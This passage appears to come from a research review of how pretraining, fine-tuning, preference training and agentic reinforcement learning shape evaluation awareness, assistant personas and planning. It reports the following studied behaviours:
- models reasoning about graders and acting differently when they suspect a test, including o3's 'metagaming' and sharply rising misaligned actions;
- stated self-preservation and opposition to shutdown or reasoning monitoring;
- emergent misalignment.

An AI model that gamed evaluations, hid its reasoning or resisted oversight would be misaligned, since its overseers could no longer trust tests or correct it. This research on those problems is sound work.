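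At the end of ordinary pretraining, only about 1.2% of the model's readable chains of reasoning contained such a passage. The rate was high throughout supervised fine-tuning and fell sharply after preference training. It rose again during reasoning training, by about 1.5 times on average across the benchmarks and by 2 to 2.5 times on the benchmark with the most realistic prompts.

The 1.2% figure may understate the importance of pretraining. The released base model, which had also gone through midtraining and training on long documents, scored about 15% in the same project. A reader who extended the experiment found that most of the jump seemed to come from the long-document data. The prompt format probably matters too. The researchers had to use one meant for the finished reasoning model, and the model followed it only 68% of the time at the last pretraining checkpoint.

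Supervised fine-tuning made Olmo 3 mention the possibility of a test more often, mainly because the training data contained such remarks. DeepSeek-R1 had written the answers used for fine-tuning, so Olmo 3 was learning to write like R1. The researchers found 6,735 safety prompts that appeared in the data for both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. R1 mentioned a possible test in 21% of its answers to these prompts. In the preference data, 8% of the preferred answers and 1.6% of the rejected ones did so.

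The fall after preference training is harder to explain. The researchers suggest that the model learned from many preferred answers without such remarks, since 8% is well below 21%. But direct preference optimization compares the two answers in each pair. Suppose that remarks appear independently in a share *a* of preferred answers and a share *b* of rejected ones, and that nothing else about the answers matters. Training then moves the model's rate from *p*₀ to *p*, where

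log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = log(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)) + (1/*β*) · [log(*a*/(1 − *a*)) − log(*b*/(1 − *b*))]

and *β* is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With *a* at 8% and *b* at 1.6%, the bracket is positive, so the rate should have risen. Something else that distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, perhaps their style, probably pushed the remarks out.

Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, so copying cannot directly explain the later rise during reasoning training. The training could still have amplified a habit that the model had copied earlier. The Allen Institute did not release the model's answers from this stage, so the researchers could not check them.

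The Olmo and o3 percentages also measure somewhat different suspicions. Most of the 444 prompts openly ask for something harmful, so a model can reasonably wonder whether the user is probing its limits. In the o3 scenarios, the model suspected that somebody had invented the whole situation to see how it would behave, and that kind of suspicion undermines a safety test more.

### Words and internal signals

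Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested Olmo 3 at the same stages. They looked for awareness in the network's words and also used a linear probe to look for it in the activations. To build the probe, they took 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a real user or an evaluator, and averaged the differences in activations across the pairs to get a direction. Projecting a new prompt's activations onto this direction gives a score for how much the prompt resembles a test. They measured the probe's success by AUROC, the chance that a random test prompt scores higher than a random real one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

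In the base model, the probe already separated tests from real use. It did so significantly better after supervised fine-tuning, and its performance then stayed about the same. The directions from the three post-trained stages were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. The base direction was less similar to the later ones, with cosine similarities of 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger one.

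Evaluation awareness expressed in words followed a different trend. The table gives the percentage of answers in which a judge found any sign of it, across 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark.

| Stage | Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | Olmo 3, 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| After preference training | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| After reasoning training | 3.2 | 6.1 |

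In the larger model, reasoning training raised the rate by more than half while the internal signal stayed stable. Preference training did not produce the collapse seen with the 444 harmful requests, so the collapse may depend on the kind of prompt. Almost all the signs were weak or ambiguous. The models also had only 1,024 tokens for each answer, which would cut off some remarks.

Prompts that the probe scored as more test-like were hardly more likely to produce a remark about evaluation. Across six open models, the rank correlation between probe score and such remarks never exceeded 0.19, and for most models it was no higher than the correlation for a random direction. Yet pushing activations towards the test-like end of the probe's direction made several models write more about evaluation. The internal signal can therefore influence what a model writes, but it does not determine it on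 ordinary prompts.

Aranguri, of Goodfire, explains part of this mismatch. He measured how likely the open model Kimi K2.5 was to write "The user might be testing" at each sentence break in its reasoning, by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in that phrase. For a given prompt, the probability was nearly the same in answers that mentioned a test and answers that did not. Whether an answer mentioned a test explained 0.4% of the variance in this measure, while whether its prompt produced any such mention in 100 attempts explained 24.9%. Much of the difference between answers to the same prompt therefore comes from random sampling. If o3 works similarly, a rate of 20.6% does not rule out suspicion of a test in the other 79.4% of samples.

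### Model size against post-training

If pretraining supplies most of a model's ability to recognize tests, larger models should be better at it. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, report that awareness follows a power law, growing in proportion to a fixed power of model size. They trained linear probes on 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion weights and tested them on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset. They measured each model's awareness by how far its AUROC was from 0.5, using the probe that was farthest.

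The evidence for a power law is thin. Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen models out of the main analysis because their awareness did not grow with size, and the largest Gemma model was an outlier among those they kept. Changing the chat template substantially changed the result for a 20-billion-parameter model. Larger models tend to have more layers, so scoring each model by its best layer gives larger models more chances at a high score. The measured distance from 0.5 cannot exceed 0.5, so no power law could continue indefinitely. All the models were instruction-tuned, so the study cannot show what post-training adds.

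In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 models, including base models. They asked each model to sort 500 conversations into tests and real use. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. A model ten times larger scored only about 0.07 higher on average, whereas instruction tuning added 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. At that rate, instruction tuning raised the score as much as making the model 5 to 270 times larger. Their results also conflict more directly with the power law, because their best probe score on the Situational Awareness Dataset, 0.86, came from a Llama model with only one billion weights.

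Some of the gain from instruction tuning probably comes from the model getting better at answering questions. A base model may have the relevant information but respond badly when asked to classify a transcript. However, Heidari and colleagues' probe doesn't require the model to answer anything, and it also improved after supervised fine-tuning, so the distinction inside the network seems to become clearer too. Supervised fine-tuning also teaches a model that it is an AI assistant, which the next section discusses.

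Thinking longer when answering helped the Qwen3 models little in recognizing tests. Switching on long thinking changed their scores by less than 0.015, although the same switch greatly improves performance in mathematics. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of reasoning training itself.

To a large extent, the sorting task measures sensitivity to format. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts that separated the format of a benchmark from the purpose of an evaluation, the best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is practically chance. They also compared six measures of evaluation awareness across the models, and only one of the 15 pairwise correlations between the measures was significant. A law for one measure would therefore be of little use in predicting the others.

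### Four explanations for the rise

Reinforcement learning might teach a model new facts about tests, or make it more likely to use what it already knows. It might also amplify remarks copied from training data, or merely lead the model to write down thoughts that already influenced it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) similarly distinguishes between recognizing an evaluation, saying so, and acting on it. The table shows what each explanation predicts for successive checkpoints of one training run.

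| Explanation | Sorting tests from real use when asked | Unprompted remarks | Effect on conduct of beliefs about the grader | Remarks if developers filter them out of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New knowledge | Improves | Increase | Grows | Still increase |
| Readier use of old knowledge | Stays level | Increase | Grows | Still increase |
| Imitation of data | Stays level | Increase | Stays level | Stop increasing |
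| Mere verbalization | Stays level | Increase | Stays level | Still increase |

The first column is evidence against new knowledge. o3's ability to sort transcripts did not significantly improve, and Olmo 3's internal distinction stayed stable after supervised fine-tuning. Sorting finished transcripts may be easier or harder than noticing a test while working on a task, so these measurements could have missed a small gain in knowledge.

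*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested checkpoints from the same o3 run without relying on what the model wrote about tests. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the second copy's these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. At the early checkpoint, the first copy broke the promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. At the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap attributable to beliefs about the grader had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

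The late checkpoint might simply have absorbed the documents better. To check for this kind of problem, Højmark and colleagues also set other authorities against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, over harmless coding style choices. The effect of beliefs about these authorities changed comparatively little over training, while the grader's influence tended to grow. This is good evidence that training changed more than how readily the model writes down its thoughts. However, the evidence concerns how strongly grading influences the model, which is not quite the same as whether the model detects a test.

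Other experiments confirm that awareness can affect a model's behavior even when the model doesn't mention it. *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, by Montoya, Haskins and Adams, used models trained to add a harmless kind of annotation to their code more often during tests, so the annotations give a visible sign that a model has recognized a test. After every detected remark about evaluation was removed from the reasoning, there was still a 7-point difference between tests and real use in one model and a 65-point difference in another. *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?*, by Kroiz, Kocher and Hua, also found awareness without remarks. Researchers created these models to demonstrate the effect, so the results show that it is possible, but not how common it is in ordinary models.

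Remarks about evaluation in a model's reasoning sometimes also affect its behavior, though the effect seems to vary with the model and the task. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes experiments in which removing such remarks increased covert misbehavior and adding them reduced it. Goodfire found that they made Kimi K2.5 refuse more. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which the same kind of change had at most small effects on other open reasoning models.

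Imitation clearly explains part of Olmo 3's history. It may also explain a trend in Anthropic's interviews with its models. About 20% of summarized opinions from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 included the concern that the models' self-reports are a product of training, compared with about 80% from Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic suggests that newer training data may discuss the issue more, and does not attribute the increase to advanced self-awareness.

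Imitation is a weaker explanation for the growth of evaluation-aware reasoning, in which a model considers whether it is being tested. Hobbhahn reports that Apollo Research and OpenAI removed transcripts containing such reasoning from the early, selective stage of a short alignment training run, and that the reasoning still increased later in the run. The filtering removed the most direct examples to copy, though the model had presumably already read about AI tests during pretraining.

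The o3 results therefore best fit the explanation that training made the model readier to use knowledge it already had. Olmo 3 most likely copied the remarks first, and reasoning training then amplified them. So the same rise in a finished model's remarks can have different causes. According to Hobbhahn, the awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 came mostly from alignment training, while o3's came from capability training.

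### Why training on other tasks would raise it

No developer set out to reward o3 for thinking about oversight, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya propose that such metagaming helps a model earn reward on many kinds of task, so enough reinforcement learning may favor it wherever the model is capable of it. Højmark and colleagues cite supporting evidence from Anthropic, which found that unspoken reasoning about graders grew during the training of Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic pushed the model's activations away from its representation of the grader, the model earned less reward. Agentic tasks may encourage such reasoning especially strongly, because the model can search its environment for signs of how the grading works.

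This result partly supports the view that capabilities are released together, since training for engineering and other skills also increased a kind of situational awareness that nobody intended. It also fits the view that capabilities are released unevenly, because the training indirectly rewarded reasoning about graders. We don't need to assume a faculty shared with planning or persuasion to explain the result, and neither o3 study measured those two abilities at the same checkpoints.

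The interval between capabilities also depends on which threshold a developer watches. One possible threshold is the ability to tell tests from real use, and o3 did not get significantly closer to it during this training. Another is mentioning the possibility of a test, without being asked, in a tenth of alignment scenarios. o3 crossed that threshold partway through one run, with no new pretraining. The second threshold matters more for interpreting safety tests, because knowledge that a model never applies cannot distort the results.

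Later training can make that threshold hard to monitor. In the record-keeping scenario, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for its own reasons, or to stop writing down its guesses about oversight. The metagaming rate fell only slightly on an impossible coding task, from 62.1% to 58.3%, and rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the scenario where high scores block deployment.

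Olmo 3 is the best available model for testing the four explanations together. Researchers could remove remarks about tests from its long-document and fine-tuning data, repeat the later training, and run the sorting task and Højmark and colleagues' experiment on each checkpoint. If the model still made more remarks about tests as training went on, and the grader's influence grew while the sorting score stayed level, imitation would no longer be a plausible explanation. Giving each checkpoint planning puzzles and a persuasion task would also show whether those abilities improve during the same weeks of training.

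## What training an assistant persona adds to a model

Supervised fine-tuning sharpened Olmo 3's internal distinction between tests and real use. It also taught the model to answer as a single character, an AI assistant, and the two changes may be connected. Learning to be a single named assistant might give a model a representation of itself, steadier goals, and facts about its own situation, all at once. Steadier goals would help with long plans, so this training could release part of situational awareness and part of planning together, using only the small amount of compute that post-training requires.

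### From any character to one assistant

A base model has no character of its own and continues a text in whatever voice suits the text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic describe a story that Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model continued, in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To write this well, the model must keep track of what each of them believes and wants. Marks and colleagues call such simulated characters personas, and argue that post-training takes one persona, the Assistant, and refines its traits, beliefs and goals.

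The three parts follow fairly naturally from this account. To predict the Assistant's next line, the network needs some representation of the Assistant, which can serve as a self-model. Because the same character answers every user, its preferences should vary less than those of a base model's many characters. When the model speaks as the Assistant, facts about the Assistant are also facts about the speaker. In a 2023 experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although no training example had shown it doing so. Marks and colleagues don't claim that the three parts must arrive together, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior their account explains.

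### What assistants say about themselves

The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) has over 13,000 questions in seven categories, according to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). According to Maczan's summary of the result in *As a Language Model* (2026), base models scored above chance on facts about their own situation, and chat models scored noticeably higher. Pretraining had therefore supplied some of this knowledge before assistant training. Chat models may have scored higher partly because they are better at answering questions.

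Maczan also separated the effect of training from that of the chat template, the markers that label the user's and the assistant's turns. Maczan asked eight base models with 1 to 9 billion weights, and their instruction-tuned versions, about themselves. The table shows how often a judge found two kinds of statement in the answers.

| Condition | Disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" | Claims of experience such as "I feel" |
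|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 12% | 5.5% |
| Instruction-tuned, plain text | 36% | 15% |
| Instruction-tuned, chat template | 53% | 1% |

Disclaimers rose by 41 points, 24 from training and 17 from the template. The same trained weights produced claims of feelings fifteen times as often without the template as with it. Much of what looks like a stable self-description therefore depends on formatting, which is a problem for any test that uses different formats to ask a base model and a chat model about themselves.

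In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that training on human preferences made models express a greater desire to avoid shutdown. *The state of ai consciousness research* recounts that preference-trained models also strongly endorsed statements such as "I am phenomenally conscious", while base models endorsed them more weakly. Developers did not yet routinely train assistants to deny having inner states. Later post-training produced the opposite answers, so the 2022 results probably reflect the training data of the time more than a general effect of preference training.

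*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tested models' choices instead of asking them what they want. Each model saw benchmark scores for an old AI system and a slightly better replacement, and had to decide whether to switch. It answered once as the old system and once as the replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which the model voted to keep the old system when playing it and to switch when playing the replacement. Thirteen of 23 models scored above 40%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 3.5%. A model answering at random would score 25%, but it would also vote against itself in both roles another 25% of the time, which the tested models almost never did.

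These votes are poor evidence of a steady wish to survive. The preference reversed whenever the prompt assigned the other role, so the models mostly favored whichever system they were playing. Anyone who tested only the first role would have recorded a desire for self-preservation. Longer thinking also reduced the effect. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 85.6% with thinking off to 41.6% with it on.

### Describing behavior that nobody described to the model

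Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior without describing it. Some models learned to choose gambles over safe rewards, and others learned to write insecure code or to get a conversation partner to say a particular word. When asked about themselves, the models could often describe what they had learned to do. This looks like good evidence for a self-model, because the training data contained no self-description to copy.

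Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the three experiments and found a simpler mechanism. A very small change to one layer made all answers about risk and 85% of answers about insecure code accurate. Adding one fixed vector to the model's activations worked about as well. But the vectors for risk and insecure code pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and swapping them produced the right self-description in only 10% to 22% of answers.

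If one self-model represented all the model's habits, the two vectors would probably have more in common. A vector that pushes a model toward risky choices could also make it more likely to say "risk" when asked which it prefers, even if the model has no self-knowledge. The experiments also started from instruction-tuned models, so they don't show whether assistant training made the self-descriptions possible.

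An older result is harder to explain this way. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict properties of their own hypothetical answers did so better than other models trained on the same data. When the experimenters changed a model's behavior, its predictions changed too.

### The persona inside the network

Chen and colleagues (2025) later identified persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as "evil" or sycophancy. As Marks and colleagues describe the work, adding such a vector brings out the trait, and training data, system prompts and examples in the prompt can all shift the model's activations along the same direction.

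The persona account helps explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code also makes it express a desire to harm people. On this account, sabotaging code is evidence of a malicious character, so training on it makes the whole character more malicious, which can change many values at once. The broad effect disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because writing it then suggests obedience.

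A model's description of itself often changes along with its values. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful, and these ratings moved back after further training realigned them. But *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that self-reports can differ from behavior, depending on the subject of the fine-tuning. Training a model on self-descriptions can also change its behavior. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), ordinary models fine-tuned on a misaligned model's statements about itself also became misaligned, mainly in agentic tests.

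In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant persona in the activations of three open models. They had the models play 275 characters, averaged each model's activations for each character, and compared the results with the model's default behavior. The main direction of variation ran from bards and ghosts at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other, with the default Assistant close to the reviewers and consultants. They defined the Assistant axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average across all the characters.

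This axis exists in some form before post-training. When Lu and colleagues pushed base models toward the Assistant end, the models more often completed "My job is to" with the work of a therapist or consultant, writing as helpful people rather than as AI systems. Pretraining seems to have supplied the helpful character, which post-training then made the default and identified as an AI.

Steering chat models away from the Assistant end could remove that information. When Qwen 3 32B was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but after steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering toward the Assistant end made models less likely to comply with harmful requests that also told them to play a harmful character.

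Lu and colleagues then set a lower limit on how far the model could move from the Assistant. If *h* is the activation at a layer, *v* the axis (scaled to length 1) and *τ* the limit, they replaced *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0),

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how far *h* points along the axis. This changes nothing when the model is already above the limit and otherwise raises it to *τ*. Applied to several layers, the limit cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following or emotional intelligence. One direction thus affects both what a model takes itself to be and how it behaves, while most of its general skills seem not to depend on it.

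### Changing one part at a time

If the three parts form a bundle, changing one should change the others. *Consciousness Cluster* tests this fairly directly. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 600 examples in which it claimed to be conscious but still identified as an AI, then tested 20 preferences that the examples did not mention. The model's responses became more opposed to shutdown and to people monitoring its reasoning, and more in favor of its own autonomy. Its responses about adversarial testing and having a body did not clearly change. The effects were weaker in two open models.

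Changing how a model describes itself can therefore change its stated goals without changing the basic facts it gives about itself. But telling the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious had a much stronger effect than the fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 already had a detailed picture of what a conscious AI would want, presumably from pretraining, and a little prompting was enough to bring it out. The fine-tuned model acted on its new preferences only when asked for its own contribution. For example, it added limits to a proposal for monitoring AI reasoning.

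A model's preferences can also change while its identity stays fixed. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied long coding sessions at various points and asked the model an unrelated question in each copy. A model that denied having preferences in a fresh chat might name Python as its favorite language after hours of coding. In tests based on one long session, 17 of 23 models moved at least 0.3 points away from their usual assistant style on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with the same models after meaningless filler text. Across 57 sessions, answers to explicit questions about identity still scored near the top of the scale.

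A model can evidently identify itself as an AI without expressing stable preferences. The size of the shift is uncertain, however. The main judge found an average shift of only 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5 across all sessions, and five judges disagreed about its direction. Naming a favorite programming language is also very different from pursuing a goal.

Lu and colleagues found that ordinary coding conversations kept models close to the Assistant, while emotional conversations and discussions of AI consciousness moved them away. Their conversations had at most 15 turns, and they measured activations rather than style, which may explain why their results differ from Ding and colleagues'. Neither study suggests that the persona gradually weakens. The latest user message largely predicted a model's position on the axis, and the shift that Ding and colleagues found in coding sessions appeared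 early and did not grow. Context seems to reset the persona continually, which makes it a weak basis for goals that must last through a long plan, unless a scaffold keeps restating them.

Research on preferences suggests the same thing. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that the two differ substantially in models and that whether a model's values look consistent depends strongly on how researchers elicit them.

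A scaffold can also supply a persona, and an agent can stop identifying with that persona when the scaffold no longer sends its description. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) studies an agent named Paul that ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Because of a fault, the software sent Paul's description only with the first message of a session, though the conversation history remained. After routine automated checks, the agent began to treat Paul as somebody else and denied that it could reach its user on Discord, the chat service they were both using.

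In controlled repeats, 37 of 40 sessions without the description showed some such failure, compared with none of the 20 sessions that kept it. Restoring the description fixed the problem in all ten sessions tested, even after Fraile Navarro removed the explicit note that the channel was Discord. Here the agent's identity and its grasp of its situation did change together. Some agents returned to normal conversation without the description, but when asked who was speaking, only one of 18 still answered as Paul. The others answered as Claude, the identity Anthropic had trained into the model, which suggests that training gives a model a much more durable name than a prompt does.

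### Role-play or a real self-model

Many researchers regard a language model as a simulator that can play any character and identifies with none. In this view, post-training only determines which character usually appears. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarizes a related argument by the writer nostalgebraist that the Assistant began as a badly specified fictional character, which the model filled in with patterns from its training data. Behavior outside the chat format supports this view. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat markers, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as if it were part of a programming notebook instead of writing a poem.

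In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) propose that post-training turns the simulator into something that recognizes its own actions. They measured entropy, −Σ *p* log *p* over the possible next tokens, which is low when a model is confident about what comes next. Post-trained models had three to four times lower entropy on text they were writing themselves than on other text. In Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight model, this difference was essentially absent before post-training. It appeared after supervised fine-tuning, but only in the assistant's turn. It then spread to other formats after preference training and grew further with reasoning training.

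A model doesn't necessarily need a concept of itself to recognize its own text. Asvin G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to a simpler mechanism: unsurprising input makes the model more confident about its output. Base models already have a weaker form of this mechanism. Models also recognized their own writing when they were playing pirates or scientists, although the effect was strongest for the default Assistant.

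Another form of self-monitoring appears in post-training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The base version of Gemma 3 27B said yes about 40% of the time, whether or not a concept had been injected. The chat version gave no false alarms and detected 10.8% of the injections at one setting. Removing the direction responsible for refusals raised detection to 63.8%, with 7.3% false alarms, so training the model to deny having thoughts had probably hidden much of the ability.

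Preference training produced this ability in Olmo 3.1, but supervised fine-tuning did not. Preference data on any one subject was enough to produce some of it, so training on comparisons between better and worse answers seems to matter more than training on how to be an assistant. This is a problem for the bundling claim, which requires persona training to supply a self-model as a whole. These experiments suggest several separate abilities that appear at different stages.

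The best evidence against pure role-play comes from a test of the model's goals. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model likes and one it dislikes. In one version, the model gave an 88% chance to the result that led to a probability puzzle and a 1% chance to the result that led to a request for help poisoning a city's water. Across 50 versions, it consistently favored the outcome it preferred, while its base model typically stayed near 50%. Because the model was completing the user's message, a preference that belonged only to the Assistant character should have had no effect.

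Marks and colleagues say the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own. In either case, post-training had made some preferences stable enough to persist when the model writes as someone other than the Assistant. Situational awareness can also grow without any such change in character, as o3's metagaming did with no misaligned persona behind it. Marks and colleagues think that much more post-training could produce goals that belong to no persona, although they had not noticed their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when developers substantially expanded post-training.

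## Training on agentic tasks: planning, tool use and models of the environment

Reinforcement learning in agentic environments is now an important part of post-training. These environments are simulated shops, computers and games in which a model acts, sees the result and acts again. Long tasks require planning, skill with tools and some idea of what each action will do, so training on them could improve all three together.

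### One task from instruction to reward

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment by its hidden states, the actions it allows, a rule for how actions change the state, the observations it returns, and a reward. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent receives an instruction to buy an item with certain features. It writes some reasoning and then an action, such as a search query. Software carries out the action and returns the text of a results page. The agent never sees the shop's full catalogue, so it has to choose each action based on its earlier actions and observations. When it buys something, a program scores the purchase.

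The score does not show which skills produced it. A run can fail because the agent planned badly, misused the search tool or did not foresee where a link would lead, and training can raise the score by fixing any of these problems. Training can also teach the agent how the task is graded, as it seems to have done with o3.

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), Xi, Guo and colleagues give the basic training rule, which changes the weights in the direction

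𝔼[ *R*(*τ*) · Σₜ ∇ log *π*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) ].

Here *τ* is a whole run, *R*(*τ*) is its final reward, and *π*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the probability that the model takes action *a*ₜ after the history *s*ₜ. The same reward multiplies the term for every action in the run. GRPO replaces *R* with a weight based on how the run's reward compares with the rest of its group, but it still uses one weight for the whole run. If two of eight runs succeed, every action in those two gets a weight of +1.73 and every action in the other six gets −0.58. If an agent makes an excellent plan but fails because it mistypes its last command, training makes both the plan and the mistake less likely.

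Good plans receive higher weights on average, but the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. Suppose half of all runs open with a better plan, which raises the chance of success from 20% to 30%. The better opening then receives a weight about 0.23 higher on average, while weights vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1. It takes roughly 300 runs for that difference to reach twice its standard error. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network to estimate the reward still to come after each step. If the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.3 after the opening, PPO credits the opening directly. GRPO omits this network to save memory and computation.

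A single reward can train tool use and planning together, but it will probably improve tool use sooner. A malformed tool call often makes a run fail, so it strongly affects the reward, whereas the choice between two workable plans may change the chance of success by only a few percentage points.

### Transfer between environments

Xi and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, in one environment at a time and tested them in all five. Besides WebShop, the environments were SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items in a text version of Minecraft), AlfWorld (household chores) and BabyAI (moving around a grid). The table gives the larger model's scores.

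| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| AlfWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The average gain was 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in the others, so about 8% of the improvement transferred (about 7% for the smaller model). If training had mostly improved a general ability to plan, far more of the gain should have transferred.

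Training carried over much better to harder tasks in the same environment than to new environments. Training the larger model only on WebShop's easy tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. The agents seem to have learned a lot about how each environment works, which also helps with its hard tasks.

Some skills did transfer. SearchQA training added 18 points on WebShop, because the agent had learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole instruction into the search bar. WebShop training added only two points on SearchQA. The worst failure came after BabyAI training, when the WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent came to depend on the list. On BabyAI itself, the training looked successful and made the smaller model more efficient, cutting its average run from 10.8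 turns to 4.2.

Training in a second environment helped in some cases. Training on WebShop alone raised the TextCraft score by 7 points, and further training in any of three other environments brought the gain to at least 10. But all three agents trained on TextCraft and then in another environment got worse at AlfWorld. Two environments are far too few to test the effect of training on hundreds, and models this small may generalize less well than current frontier models.

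*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that training transfers better from environments with rich state information and complex planning. To test the effect of richer state information, the researchers added small amounts of irrelevant content to the agent's observations, which consistently made the agent more robust in other domains. An agent that has to pick out the relevant facts probably can't rely as much on a fixed layout.

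*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of trends in training environments, reports strong transfer among mathematics, code and science, but finds that training in other fields helps little with abstract logic. It attributes the difference to how heavily pretraining data cover each subject. Training on harder problems can also make performance collapse on similar but simpler ones. The pretraining explanation fits the view that pretraining limits what later training can release, and suggests that transfer between mathematics and code is a poor guide to transfer into fields with less pretraining data.

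### Learning to predict the environment

A model that can predict what an action will do can reject bad plans before trying them. Researchers call this ability a world model. *From Word to World* (2025) treats it as next-state prediction, in which the model predicts what the environment will return given the history and a proposed action. The paper reports that accurate world models can check risky actions before an agent takes them and generate practice runs for training.

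*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) measures whether training improves these predictions. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to predict environment responses, then compared the explicit predictions in its reasoning during command-line tasks with the real outputs. Accuracy rose from 69.9% before training to 78.3% after. In one task involving the mail software Postfix, the untrained model predicted wrongly. The trained model predicted that changing one setting would not work because Postfix rejects unknown recipients before it reads that setting, so it changed the right setting instead.

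This is good evidence that learning to predict can improve planning, but weaker evidence that rewarding a model for finishing tasks teaches it to predict, because the rewards here were for the predictions themselves. The accuracy figures also cover only turns where the model made an explicit prediction, and training may have changed which outcomes it made predictions about.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains one model in two stages with different rewards. The model first learns by reinforcement learning to predict the next state of its environment, and is rewarded for getting the meaning right rather than the exact words. It is then rewarded for task success. Because every action produces a next state, the first stage gives feedback at each step and avoids much of the difficulty of working out which actions led to a late reward.

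Researchers could ablate the stages by training one copy of a model on prediction alone, one on task success alone and one on both, with the same total compute, and then testing planning, tool use and prediction separately. If all three skills improved in the copy trained only on task success, a single reward would be enough to develop them together. BabyAI gives some reason to doubt this, since its agent could earn reward by relying on the list of actions instead of learning which actions were possible.

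### Separating the scaffold from the training

Xi and colleagues changed only the model's weights and kept the same scaffold, a standard loop of reasoning, action and observation, so training accounts for the whole rise from 26.6 to 92.0 on AlfWorld. The programming comparisons described earlier ran the same model in different scaffolds, and their large gains probably came mostly from replacing a badly matched scaffold.

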